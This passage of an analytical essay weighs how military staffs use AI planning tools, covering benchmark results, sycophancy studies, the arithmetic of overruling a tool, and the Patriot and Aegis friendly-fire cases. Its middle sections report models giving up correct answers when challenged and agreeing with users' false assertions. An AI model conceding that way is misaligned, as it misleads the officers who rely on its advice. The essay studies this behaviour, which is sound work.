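The college's wargames were closer to real planning but used a weaker model. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a week-long classified game in late May 2025 that used Donovan, the Scale AI product from the Pacific wargame. Donovan had three faults, any of which could ruin a river crossing. When players asked how long a movement would take, it guessed instead of calculating. It couldn't reason reliably about geography, and it lost track of earlier rounds unless its users managed its memory.

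The calculation fault should be the easiest to fix, since a language model can pass a sum to an ordinary calculator. But the defence program that paid for Donovan's licences did not allow the government to fund further development, so the product didn't improve. A headquarters may therefore be using a tool with faults that better commercial products no longer have, and an officer who learned on one of those newer products may not expect the faults.

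Donovan failed to mention Taiwan in a different exercise, on July 1, 2025, in which Army officers on a basic course for strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. The scenario didn't mention Taiwan either, and the lead facilitator said students had been leaving it out ever since it became less prominent in the news.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models can't reason abductively, by which they mean drawing inferences about a problem that has no precedent. The exercise is too small to support such a general claim, and Taiwan is a poor example of a problem without precedent, because large language models are trained on a great deal of writing about it. Donovan and the students both failed to bring up something relevant that was almost certainly in the training data of Donovan's model. A newer model might do better, and so might the same model if a student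 asked what the proposals had left out. The students didn't follow all of Donovan's advice, since their final proposal was much less aggressive than its first recommendation.

Omissions are still common in newer models. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) had twenty models write mission analyses for ten invented crises. For each crisis, a model read ten to twelve documents, including orders, intelligence reports and legal annexes, some of which contained conflicting figures. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the briefs, and another language model did the marking.

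The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the main group of sixteen models, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements when one document stated the answer, but only 33 percent when the answer was a judgment that no document stated. About six in ten failures were omissions. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 mentioned only "willing regional partners", which is accurate but too vague for a staff to plan with. Each brief also contained about four of the mistakes the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

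These scores don't show that a human staff would do better, because Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs to compare them with. The models also had to leave things out to stay within a 3,000-word limit, and scores rose without the limit. Four qualified planners who marked a sample of the briefs agreed with each other only moderately, so some of the "failures" are matters of opinion. Three of the four researchers work at Scale AI, which sells planning software and could benefit if buyers decide that a model alone is not enough.

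On narrower problems, AI tools easily outperformed humans in a US Air Force experiment called DASH 3. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as planning a strike or moving aircraft to another base. Evaluators judged 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the humans'. The tools took less than a minute, while the humans took about 19 minutes.

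The experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately stressed the participants and given them problems outside their normal training. The best tool scored 97 percent, but the company behind it had reformatted all the data so that its software could read it. The score also covers only the production of courses of action, one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the framework Ohlund's team uses. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. Still, the humans would have to do much better on familiar problems and under less stress to close the 49-point gap.

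Such figures can change quickly. In an earlier round of the same experiments, the software was about as accurate as people after two weeks of development, and in one case a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. An instructor who had taught students to expect three bad recommendations in ten would then have had to revise the lesson.

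### Asking the model whether it is sure

An officer who doubts a recommendation can challenge the tool and see whether it backs down. Boyce and colleagues report that when the war college's examiners did this, all four models readily yielded instead of defending a position. Grok immediately agreed when told that its answers were becoming too operational, and said it would pull back. Claude, challenged on a planning error, replied, "Of course. You're right." One panel did find it hard to move ChatGPT away from deterrence theory.

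If Claude had made an error, it was right to agree with the examiner. But a model that agrees with every challenge would have given the same reply if the examiner had been wrong.

When an officer challenges an AI planner's recommendation and the planner concedes, the concession is useful evidence of a mistake only to the extent that the planner concedes more often when it is wrong. Suppose it makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and the officer challenges them all. If the planner concedes every time, the officer learns nothing from a concession, because the chance that the advice was wrong is still 20 percent. If it instead concedes on 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 8 of the 80 right ones, about two thirds of its concessions point to a real mistake.

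Some models do the reverse. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models switched from a right answer to a wrong one 42 to 43 percent of the time when challenged, but from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5 to 14 percent of the time. At those rates, challenging 100 answers, 80 of them right, would turn about 34 right answers wrong and correct about three wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) similarly reports that challenges without an argument turn correct answers wrong and don't fix wrong ones.

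In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) got better results by letting models write longer replies. When a small model, Qwen3-4B, could write only 96 tokens after a challenge, it corrected 12 percent of its wrong answers and abandoned 8 percent of its right ones, and its overall accuracy fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 percent and abandoned 14 percent, and accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. Lee tested only small models on multiple-choice questions, but the advice is easy to follow. An officer who challenges a recommendation should let the tool work through the problem again instead of demanding a one-line answer.

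Lee also found that an apology doesn't always mean the model has changed its answer. One model opened about 80 percent of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only 20 percent of its correct answers.

Larger models vary a great deal in how readily they change an answer when questioned. An often-cited 2023 experiment, described in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), found that asking "are you sure?" changed 46 percent of answers on average across ten models. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the effect of the same question at 4 to 11 percent, and at 15 to 34 percent when the user asserts something false. The tasks differed, so the lower figures don't prove that models have become firmer. The second paper's results suggest, though, that an officer who states a mistaken view will get more false agreement than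 one who only asks a question.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven commercial models and found that the ones most easily swayed by a contrary opinion were generally not the ones most easily swayed by a bare challenge. Claude Opus 5 didn't change its answers to moral questions in either case. When challenged on arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the calculation, and 85 to 94 percent of the replies with reworked calculations ended up right. When the user stated the opposite view, Claude Haiku 4.5 was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, and it usually showed no new work.

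So the examiners' finding that every model yields no longer holds for every model and every question. But a model that never changes its answer is no more useful as a check than one that always does, because it would also keep its wrong answers. An officer should look at the model's new work, though even that can mislead. Huang and Zhang found that Sonnet 4.6 defended a wrong answer against a bare challenge more often when they had planted the faulty calculation behind it in the conversation than when only the wrong result was there.

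The most reliable way to check an answer from a chatbot is to consult a source outside the conversation. Woessner could have settled his argument with ChatGPT by reading the Geneva Conventions, and an officer who doubts the number of bridging companies can look in the division's order.

### The arithmetic of overruling

Suppose each decision has two options, one right and one wrong, and the AI planner recommends the right one with probability *q*. An officer reviews every recommendation and rejects wrong advice with probability *d* and right advice with probability *f*. Rejecting one option means choosing the other.

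The officer ends up right in two ways. The advice may be right and the officer keeps it, which happens with probability *q*(1 − *f*). Or the advice may be wrong and the officer rejects it, which happens with probability (1 − *q*)*d*. The officer's accuracy is therefore

*q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *q*)*d*.

An officer who accepts everything is right with probability *q*. Reviewing adds (1 − *q*)*d*, the mistakes the officer catches, and subtracts *qf*, the good advice the officer throws away. It beats full deference only if the first amount is larger, which means that

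*d*/*f* > *q*/(1 − *q*).

The left side measures how well the officer tells bad advice from good. The right side is the odds that the advice is right, which rise steeply as the tool improves. The table assumes an officer who catches half of the wrong recommendations (*d* = 0.5) and rejects a tenth of the right ones (*f* = 0.1), which gives a ratio of 5.

| How often the tool is right (*q*) | Accuracy if the officer always defers | Accuracy if the officer reviews | Ratio *d*/*f* needed to beat deference |
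|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 19 |

The officer is just as good at reviewing in the last row as in the second. At *q* = 0.95, only 50 of every thousand recommendations are wrong, and the officer catches 25 of them. But the officer also rejects 95 of the 950 that are right.

Even a very good reviewer can do worse than an accurate tool alone. The careful officer in the opening section's example caught 15 of 20 bad recommendations (75 percent) and rejected only 4 of 80 good ones (5 percent), a ratio of 15. That officer comfortably beats an 80-percent tool, but with a 95-percent tool would be right 94 percent of the time, slightly less often than the tool. In the Air Force's earlier experiment, the adjustment that would have taken a tool from 70 to 90 percent would also have raised the ratio an officer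 needed to beat it from 2.3 to 9. For the best tool in DASH 3, at 97 percent, the officer would need a ratio of 32.

Lee shows that challenging a model's answers raises its accuracy only if the model was right less often than *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects when challenged and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. This is the same as the officer's rule, with *c* in place of *d* and *k* in place of *f*.

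### Where the simple rule breaks down

The formula assumes that there are only two options, that mistakes are equally serious, that every recommendation is equally likely to be right, and that no enemy influences where the tool goes wrong. None of these assumptions holds in campaign planning, and when any of them fails, the officer's 5-to-1 ratio can again be good enough to justify overruling a tool that is right 95 percent of the time.

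The relative harm of the two errors is the simplest assumption to adjust. Suppose that following a bad plan does four times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Over a thousand recommendations, deferring causes 50 × 4, or 200 units of harm. Reviewing causes 25 × 4 for the bad plans the officer misses plus 95 for the good ones rejected, or 195, so overruling does slightly less harm. In general, the required ratio falls in proportion to the relative harm of following a bad plan. But rejecting good advice can also be the more harmful error, as it was when the crew of the *Vincennes* acted against correct data.

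With more than two options, the result depends on how good the officer's own plan is. There may be several workable ways to cross a river, so an officer who rejects a sound plan may still replace it with another sound one. If the officer's replacement would work 80 percent of the time, whether or not the tool's plan was sound, the ratio needed at *q* = 0.95 drops from 19 to 4.75, just within reach. If it would work only 48 percent of the time, like the human plans in DASH 3, the ratio needed is about 21. The officer's ability to plan without the machine therefore matters, because spotting a bad plan helps little if the replacement is also bad.

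Enemy deception may matter most. Colleges and laboratories measure a tool's accuracy in peacetime, on cases that nobody chose to fool it. In war, an enemy can hide units, send false signals or tamper with the data. If that cut the tool's accuracy from 95 percent to 70, the officer in the table would be right 78 percent of the time by reviewing its advice and only 70 percent by deferring to it. But an enemy who is good at deception would also try to fool the officer. If the officer then caught a fifth of the tool's mistakes instead of half, reviewing would be right 69 percent of the time, slightly less often than deferring. Officers who suspect deception need information that the enemy hasn't touched, not just more suspicion.

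Reliability also differs from task to task. Suppose 90 percent of a planning tool's recommendations concern routine matters, on which it is right 99 percent of the time, and the rest concern the enemy's intentions, on which it is right 59 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 95 percent. An officer who reviews every recommendation does worse than one who always defers, but an officer who reviews only those about the enemy's intentions raises overall accuracy to about 96.5 percent. The gap in *MA-Bench* between stated facts and inferred judgments suggests that real planning tools are also uneven, although those scores measure completeness and can't serve as values of *q*.

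As a tool improves, its easy mistakes tend to disappear first, so *d* may fall while *q* rises, which would also work against the officer. There was a hint of this in the Air Force's earlier round, where the AI-written plans contained subtle errors. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that such errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

Finally, the formula doesn't account for omissions, which made up most of the failures in *MA-Bench*. An officer who notices that a plan ignores enemy artillery can add the artillery and see what changes, without rejecting the plan. If the addition turns out to be unnecessary, it has usually wasted only a little time, which is a smaller loss than rejecting a good plan. So looking for what is missing can be worthwhile even when the tool is right about nearly everything it includes.

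### What better tools ask of a course

A course that makes officers object more can lower their accuracy even if they catch more bad advice. Suppose it raises the share of bad advice they catch from 50 to 60 percent, but also raises the share of good advice they reject from 10 to 20 percent. If the tool is right 80 percent of the time, their accuracy falls from 82 to 76 percent, below the 80 percent they would get by accepting everything. Their teachers might still think the course had worked, because the students would look more skeptical.

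With good tools, reducing false alarms matters more than catching extra errors. If the officer in the table caught every bad recommendation but still rejected a tenth of the good ones, the ratio would rise from 5 to 10, and deferring would be better once the tool's accuracy passed 91 percent. If the officer still caught only half of the bad recommendations but rejected only 2 percent of the good ones, the ratio would be 25, and reviewing would be better up to about 96 percent accuracy. Skeptics in the colleges tend to write about catching errors, but students also need practice in looking into a doubt, finding nothing wrong and letting the recommendation stand.

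Some objections are much stronger evidence than others. With a 95-percent tool and equal stakes, an officer should reject a recommendation only for a reason that turns up more than 19 times as often with wrong advice as with right advice. A bridging company that appears twice in the plan but only once in the division's order easily meets that standard, while an unfamiliar crossing site falls far short. The average officer's ratio of 5 mixes both kinds of objection, so a student who learns to act only on the strong kind can still be right to overrule very good tools.

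A weak doubt is still useful if it leads to a check. An officer who finds the crossing site odd can look at the map before deciding, and the check either turns the doubt into a strong objection or removes it. Checking takes time, which officers are more likely to have at a staff college than in a war. It also takes enough knowledge of river crossings to know what to look for, so the skeptics' case for learning to plan by hand holds here even if the officer seldom does it again.

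Students also need a rough, current estimate of *q*. A college could keep a bank of planning problems with known answers, test each new tool on them and publish the results by type of task. It could use the same problems to measure its students' *d* and *f*. The ratio isn't known even for the West Point cadets, the best-studied group of future officers, because the published figures don't show how often they rejected useful corrections.

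If those tests showed that a tool was right 99 times in 100 on some task, an officer who reviewed every answer would need a ratio of 99 to improve on it. Few people are likely to reach that ratio for fuel tables or march times. For such a task, a college should probably teach officers to accept the answer, as long as the data are sound, and to spend the time saved on the enemy's intentions, the plan's assumptions and whatever the tool has left out.

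## Do habits learned in school survive in a headquarters?

After a year of learning to question an AI planner, a major joins a staff with its own procedures, too few people and perhaps a commander who wants the software used. Nobody appears to have followed staff college graduates into their next jobs to see whether they still check the software's advice. The closest historical evidence comes from air defence, where American crews have worked with highly automated systems since the 1980s and official investigators have examined the crews' worst mistakes.

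### Patriot crews and Aegis crews

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the US Army's Patriot system with the US Navy's Aegis. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Each can leave identification to the crew, propose targets for the crew to engage, or fire by itself unless someone stops it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that the Army taught its crews to trust the system and the Navy taught its crews to trust their own judgment, and that both approaches had fatal results.

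The Army's 2002 manual for the Patriot missile system made automatic engagement the default. Two people in a van handled a battery's engagements, and the Army often gave these jobs to inexperienced soldiers, according to Army psychologist Hawley (2007) in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. (MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting equipment to its users.) Crews trained by repeating set drills. Hawley quotes official investigators who described the crews' culture as "trusting the system without question".

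On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying each radar contact, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the equipment for reading aircraft transponders might be faulty. The manual is weak evidence of what the crew of the USS *Vincennes* had learned, because it dates from three years after they shot down an Iranian airliner. Its advice might not have saved the airliner anyway, since it told sailors who were short of time and had no correct transponder reply to assume that the contact was an enemy.

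### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, a battery destroyed a British Tornado on March 23, killing both crew members. The system had misclassified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery. About a week after that, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

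The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and hit at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Largely automatic firing and operators trained to trust the software would have suited a heavy missile attack, but they were poorly suited to airspace with so many friendly aircraft. The board also blamed transponder equipment that had already performed badly in many exercises, and weak communications that could leave a battery "very much alone".

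The board thought that batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the number was one million, two fatal misclassifications would be one in 500,000 observations. No operator could learn from experience to expect such a rare error, so training would have had to teach them to expect it. Hawley found that earlier tests had revealed the problem but that operators' training never covered it.

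Crews had also lost skills. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing on the officers who controlled Patriot engagements. After 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, some of their skills in keeping track of other aircraft "have atrophied". The Army made this judgment after the losses and may not have had measurements to support it. Still, it suggests that a unit's choice of exercises can unintentionally undo earlier training.

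Putting a person in charge of firing didn't solve the problem. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of the incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed the wrong identification. Breaking Defense reports that the F/A-18 was lost after the Army introduced safety measures meant to give humans firm control. The operators had very little time. Hawley says the crew had under ten seconds to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, while a British inquiry cited in *Machine Failing* put it at about a minute.

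The best evidence on whether units keep a lesson comes from what the Army did next. It revised Patriot's software and, from autumn 2005 to summer 2006, trained a unit to test it, as Hawley's team watched. The unit completed its training events, but its crews didn't meet their performance objectives, and friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The network and the way the system tracked aircraft caused some of the trouble. But the old way of training had also persisted for more than two years after three deaths, despite the attention of two generals. A headquarters could just as easily record its annual AI exercise as complete without checking whether anyone caught a mistake.

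### What Aegis displayed on the *Vincennes*

Accounts of the 1988 shootdown disagree about what the ship's computers showed. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off. Kahn repeats the civilian identification in a later article with Horowitz and Samotin, who ran the West Point experiment with her.

They are right about the climb, but Aegis did not identify the plane as civilian. The US Defense Department's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that doing so still required human judgment.

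| | What the ship's equipment registered | What the captain heard |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, to over 13,000 feet when he fired | Descending |
| Type of aircraft | Nothing, because Aegis couldn't determine it | An Iranian F-14 fighter |
| Transponder | A code that an airliner or an attacker might send, and one brief reading of a code linked to Iranian F-14s | A code that indicated a military aircraft |

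The F-14 reading appeared on a separate indicator. Its operator had left it aimed at the airfield, which military planes also used, so it may have picked up one of them. The crew's first mistake was therefore to trust a piece of equipment too much.

The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The screen of the sailor who reported the descent should have shown a steadily climbing figure. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry for US Central Command, thought stress had probably led the sailor to perceive the attack he expected. *Machine Failing* puts more weight on the software. Aegis had no indicator of whether a plane was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads. An engineer who had served in Vietnam had argued fiercely for adding one in the 1970s. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its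 old one to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would then have seen the Navy plane descending.

The officer advising the captain on air threats could have caught the error by glancing at the console in front of him. He passed the report on instead, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had served on the ship for five years and was fully qualified, so lack of training doesn't explain the lapse. Three other crew members supported the report, but Crowe was not sure they had reached their conclusions independently. One officer suggested the plane might be an airliner, but nobody pursued the suggestion.

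Staffing and standing orders made the mistake more likely. The captain had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, and an inexperienced officer had taken over coordinating air defence. Crist thought this removed a double check on reports from the radar operators. Regional directives also required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist had them corrected.

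The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats and decided to fire on the plane about four minutes after first hearing of it. Crist thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably wasn't, because the plane was still flying towards the ship and ignoring warnings. More trust in Aegis's altitude data might have saved the airliner, but that is far from certain. The case is also a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the crew believed one faulty reading, missed or misread a correct one, and deferred to each other.

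### How far the comparison goes

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that doctrine, staffing and training shape how people use very similar machines. That is plausible, but three Patriot incidents and one Aegis incident are too few to show which service had the safer approach. The crews also had different missions, and the Patriot and Aegis incidents happened 15 years apart.

*Machine Failing* offers another explanation, that contractors designed both systems with little advice from the people who would use them. One engineer recalled that the Navy reviewed the Aegis software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Even a well-trained crew might have struggled with the resulting software. The two explanations are compatible, because the more faults the software has, the more training crews need to handle them.

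The main limitation of the Patriot case for a college is that the crews had no habit of skepticism to lose. Hawley writes that their training and their culture had both encouraged what they did. Their history shows how a unit can teach deference, but not how well the effects of a year of good teaching would last in such a unit. The adviser on the *Vincennes* is closer to a staff college graduate, though he is only one officer.

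### Orders, time and rank

Planners usually have hours where these crews had minutes, but AI may take some of that time away. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) imagines a targeting team whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights a single building. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) expects drone swarms to move too fast for people to supervise everything the software does, which would force them to trust it. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) argues instead that headquarters now have more time and lack "the willingness to say no". A headquarters could gain time and then lose it if the software drafts a plan in an hour and the commander starts wanting every plan in an hour.

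Commanders are under pressure to use AI. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites the White House's call to "aggressively adopt" it and the push for rapid change at the US Defense Department. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin caution that orders to trust a system can produce over-reliance even in people who have no bias of their own. Suppose a commander requires every plan to start from the AI planner's draft and allows 20 minutes for changes. A skeptical major will obey, and the finished plan will look much like one from a major who trusts the AI. The college could not detect this by surveying its graduates' attitudes, because they would still be skeptical.

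Sometimes an order to defer to software is right, as it is for the F/A-18 pilots who leave a catapult launch to the flight computer. They must still "closely monitor" the launch, according to the Navy manual that Kahn quotes. A launch is one narrow task, whereas campaign planning consists of many, and nobody has shown that software is reliable on all of them. A sensible order would therefore specify which outputs the staff may accept and which they must check.

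A senior officer's skepticism also has to reach the junior people who use the software. In late 2023 Paul Lushenko, an Army War College professor, surveyed nearly 100 war college students and almost 500 cadets about hypothetical AI-enhanced weapons. He reported in an article for the Modern War Institute that the cadets were more trusting, and more willing to work with a less accurate system if it contributed most to the mission. The samples weren't representative, and trust in a weapon may differ from trust in a planning tool. Still, a colonel could leave war college skeptical and then receive AI advice second-hand from junior officers who never questioned it, much as the captain of the *Vincennes* relied on spoken reports.

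The habit of checking may also fade as officers use the models. Defense One describes research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and followed the model even when they knew it was wrong. If officers do the same, a major who checked carefully at graduation could become careless within months, even without pressure from a commander.

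### Smaller staffs

Emelia Probasco's essay *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (*Foreign Affairs*, August 2026) concerns what growing use of AI could do to military skill and judgment. Probasco, who also co-wrote the Patriot and Aegis comparison, worries, among other things, that leaders will justify staff cuts by savings they expect AI to bring.

A headquarters that cuts staff because it expects AI to save work may find that the work has only changed. Suppose a planning section of 12 people receives 40 AI products a day, and each takes 15 minutes to check. That is ten hours of checking a day, or 50 minutes per person. If the section is cut to four people, each has two and a half hours of checking. If the software then doubles its output, each has five hours, and the section will probably stop checking most of the products.

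Some staff savings are real, as the XVIII Airborne Corps found when it used Maven for targeting, and a small headquarters is easier to hide from an enemy. But a headquarters' output is a poor guide to how many people it needs to catch errors. Officers also learn the work they will later judge in junior staff jobs. If the savings don't appear, a service can cancel a software licence in a day, but it needs well over a decade to produce an experienced planner.

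After the Patriot losses, the Army accepted that "two people inside a van" were no longer enough and tested a coordination centre modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. Hawley noted that the Army still had to show that a bigger team would make better decisions quickly enough. The *Vincennes* had such a centre, but the person best placed to check the altitude still didn't look.

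### Carrying the habit into a unit

Exercises with planted errors are the best supported of the measures that might preserve a school habit. Hawley quotes the Defense Science Board's call for Patriot training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The Navy had a similar weakness before the *Vincennes* sailed. Government auditors found that Aegis crews in tests could work out the direction, timing and type of the threats in advance. These findings show that predictable drills prepare people badly, but they don't prove that surprises make people better at judging a machine's advice. Hawley also describes the Army's first trial of new training methods as tentative. A headquarters would also need to list its planted errors and remove them afterwards so that none ended up in a real order.

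Exercises without AI address the kind of loss that the Army's 2003 briefing described, in which people stop practising a skill and then need it. Like a college's AI-free checkpoints, they can't test whether people will defer to the software once it is back, so a unit also needs exercises with AI.

A second measure is a standing procedure that makes officers record their own estimate before they see the AI's. Its effect on deference is unproven. Everyone in the West Point comparison gave a first answer before receiving advice, and some still gave up right answers for wrong ones. They might have done so more often without that step, but every group took it. The procedure also lets a headquarters track how often its officers change their answers and whether the changes are improvements. The software should record the time of each estimate, since busy officers may otherwise fill in the form after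 reading the AI's answer.

Some indirect evidence supports assigning someone to argue against the AI's recommendation. Adversarial questioning worked well in the experiment with intelligence analysis, but participants used it themselves rather than having one person do it for a group. Colleagues may also discount objections from someone whose job is to object. After the *Vincennes*, Crowe made the narrower recommendation that senior air-defence officers confirm or correct important reports, especially any that arrived as the captain was about to fire. In a planning staff, that would mean one named person checking the few facts on which the plan depends against the order or the map, with authority to hold up the briefing until the check is finished.

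Changing promotion so that it doesn't punish dissent has the least evidence behind it, although the incentive to stay quiet is easy to see. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that nobody on the *Vincennes* faced discipline. Crowe thought the senior officers had acted reasonably in relying on their team, since no one can double-check everything in a battle. That may be fair, but an officer who wrongly delayed the decision could have lost the ship. An Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. Planners rarely face such a choice, so their commanders can be more tolerant of delay. Rewarding officers for the number of objections they raise would be as much of a mistake here as in a classroom. A commander writing an officer's evaluation could instead judge the reasons the officer gave for accepting or rejecting the AI's advice,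 based on what the officer could have known at the time.
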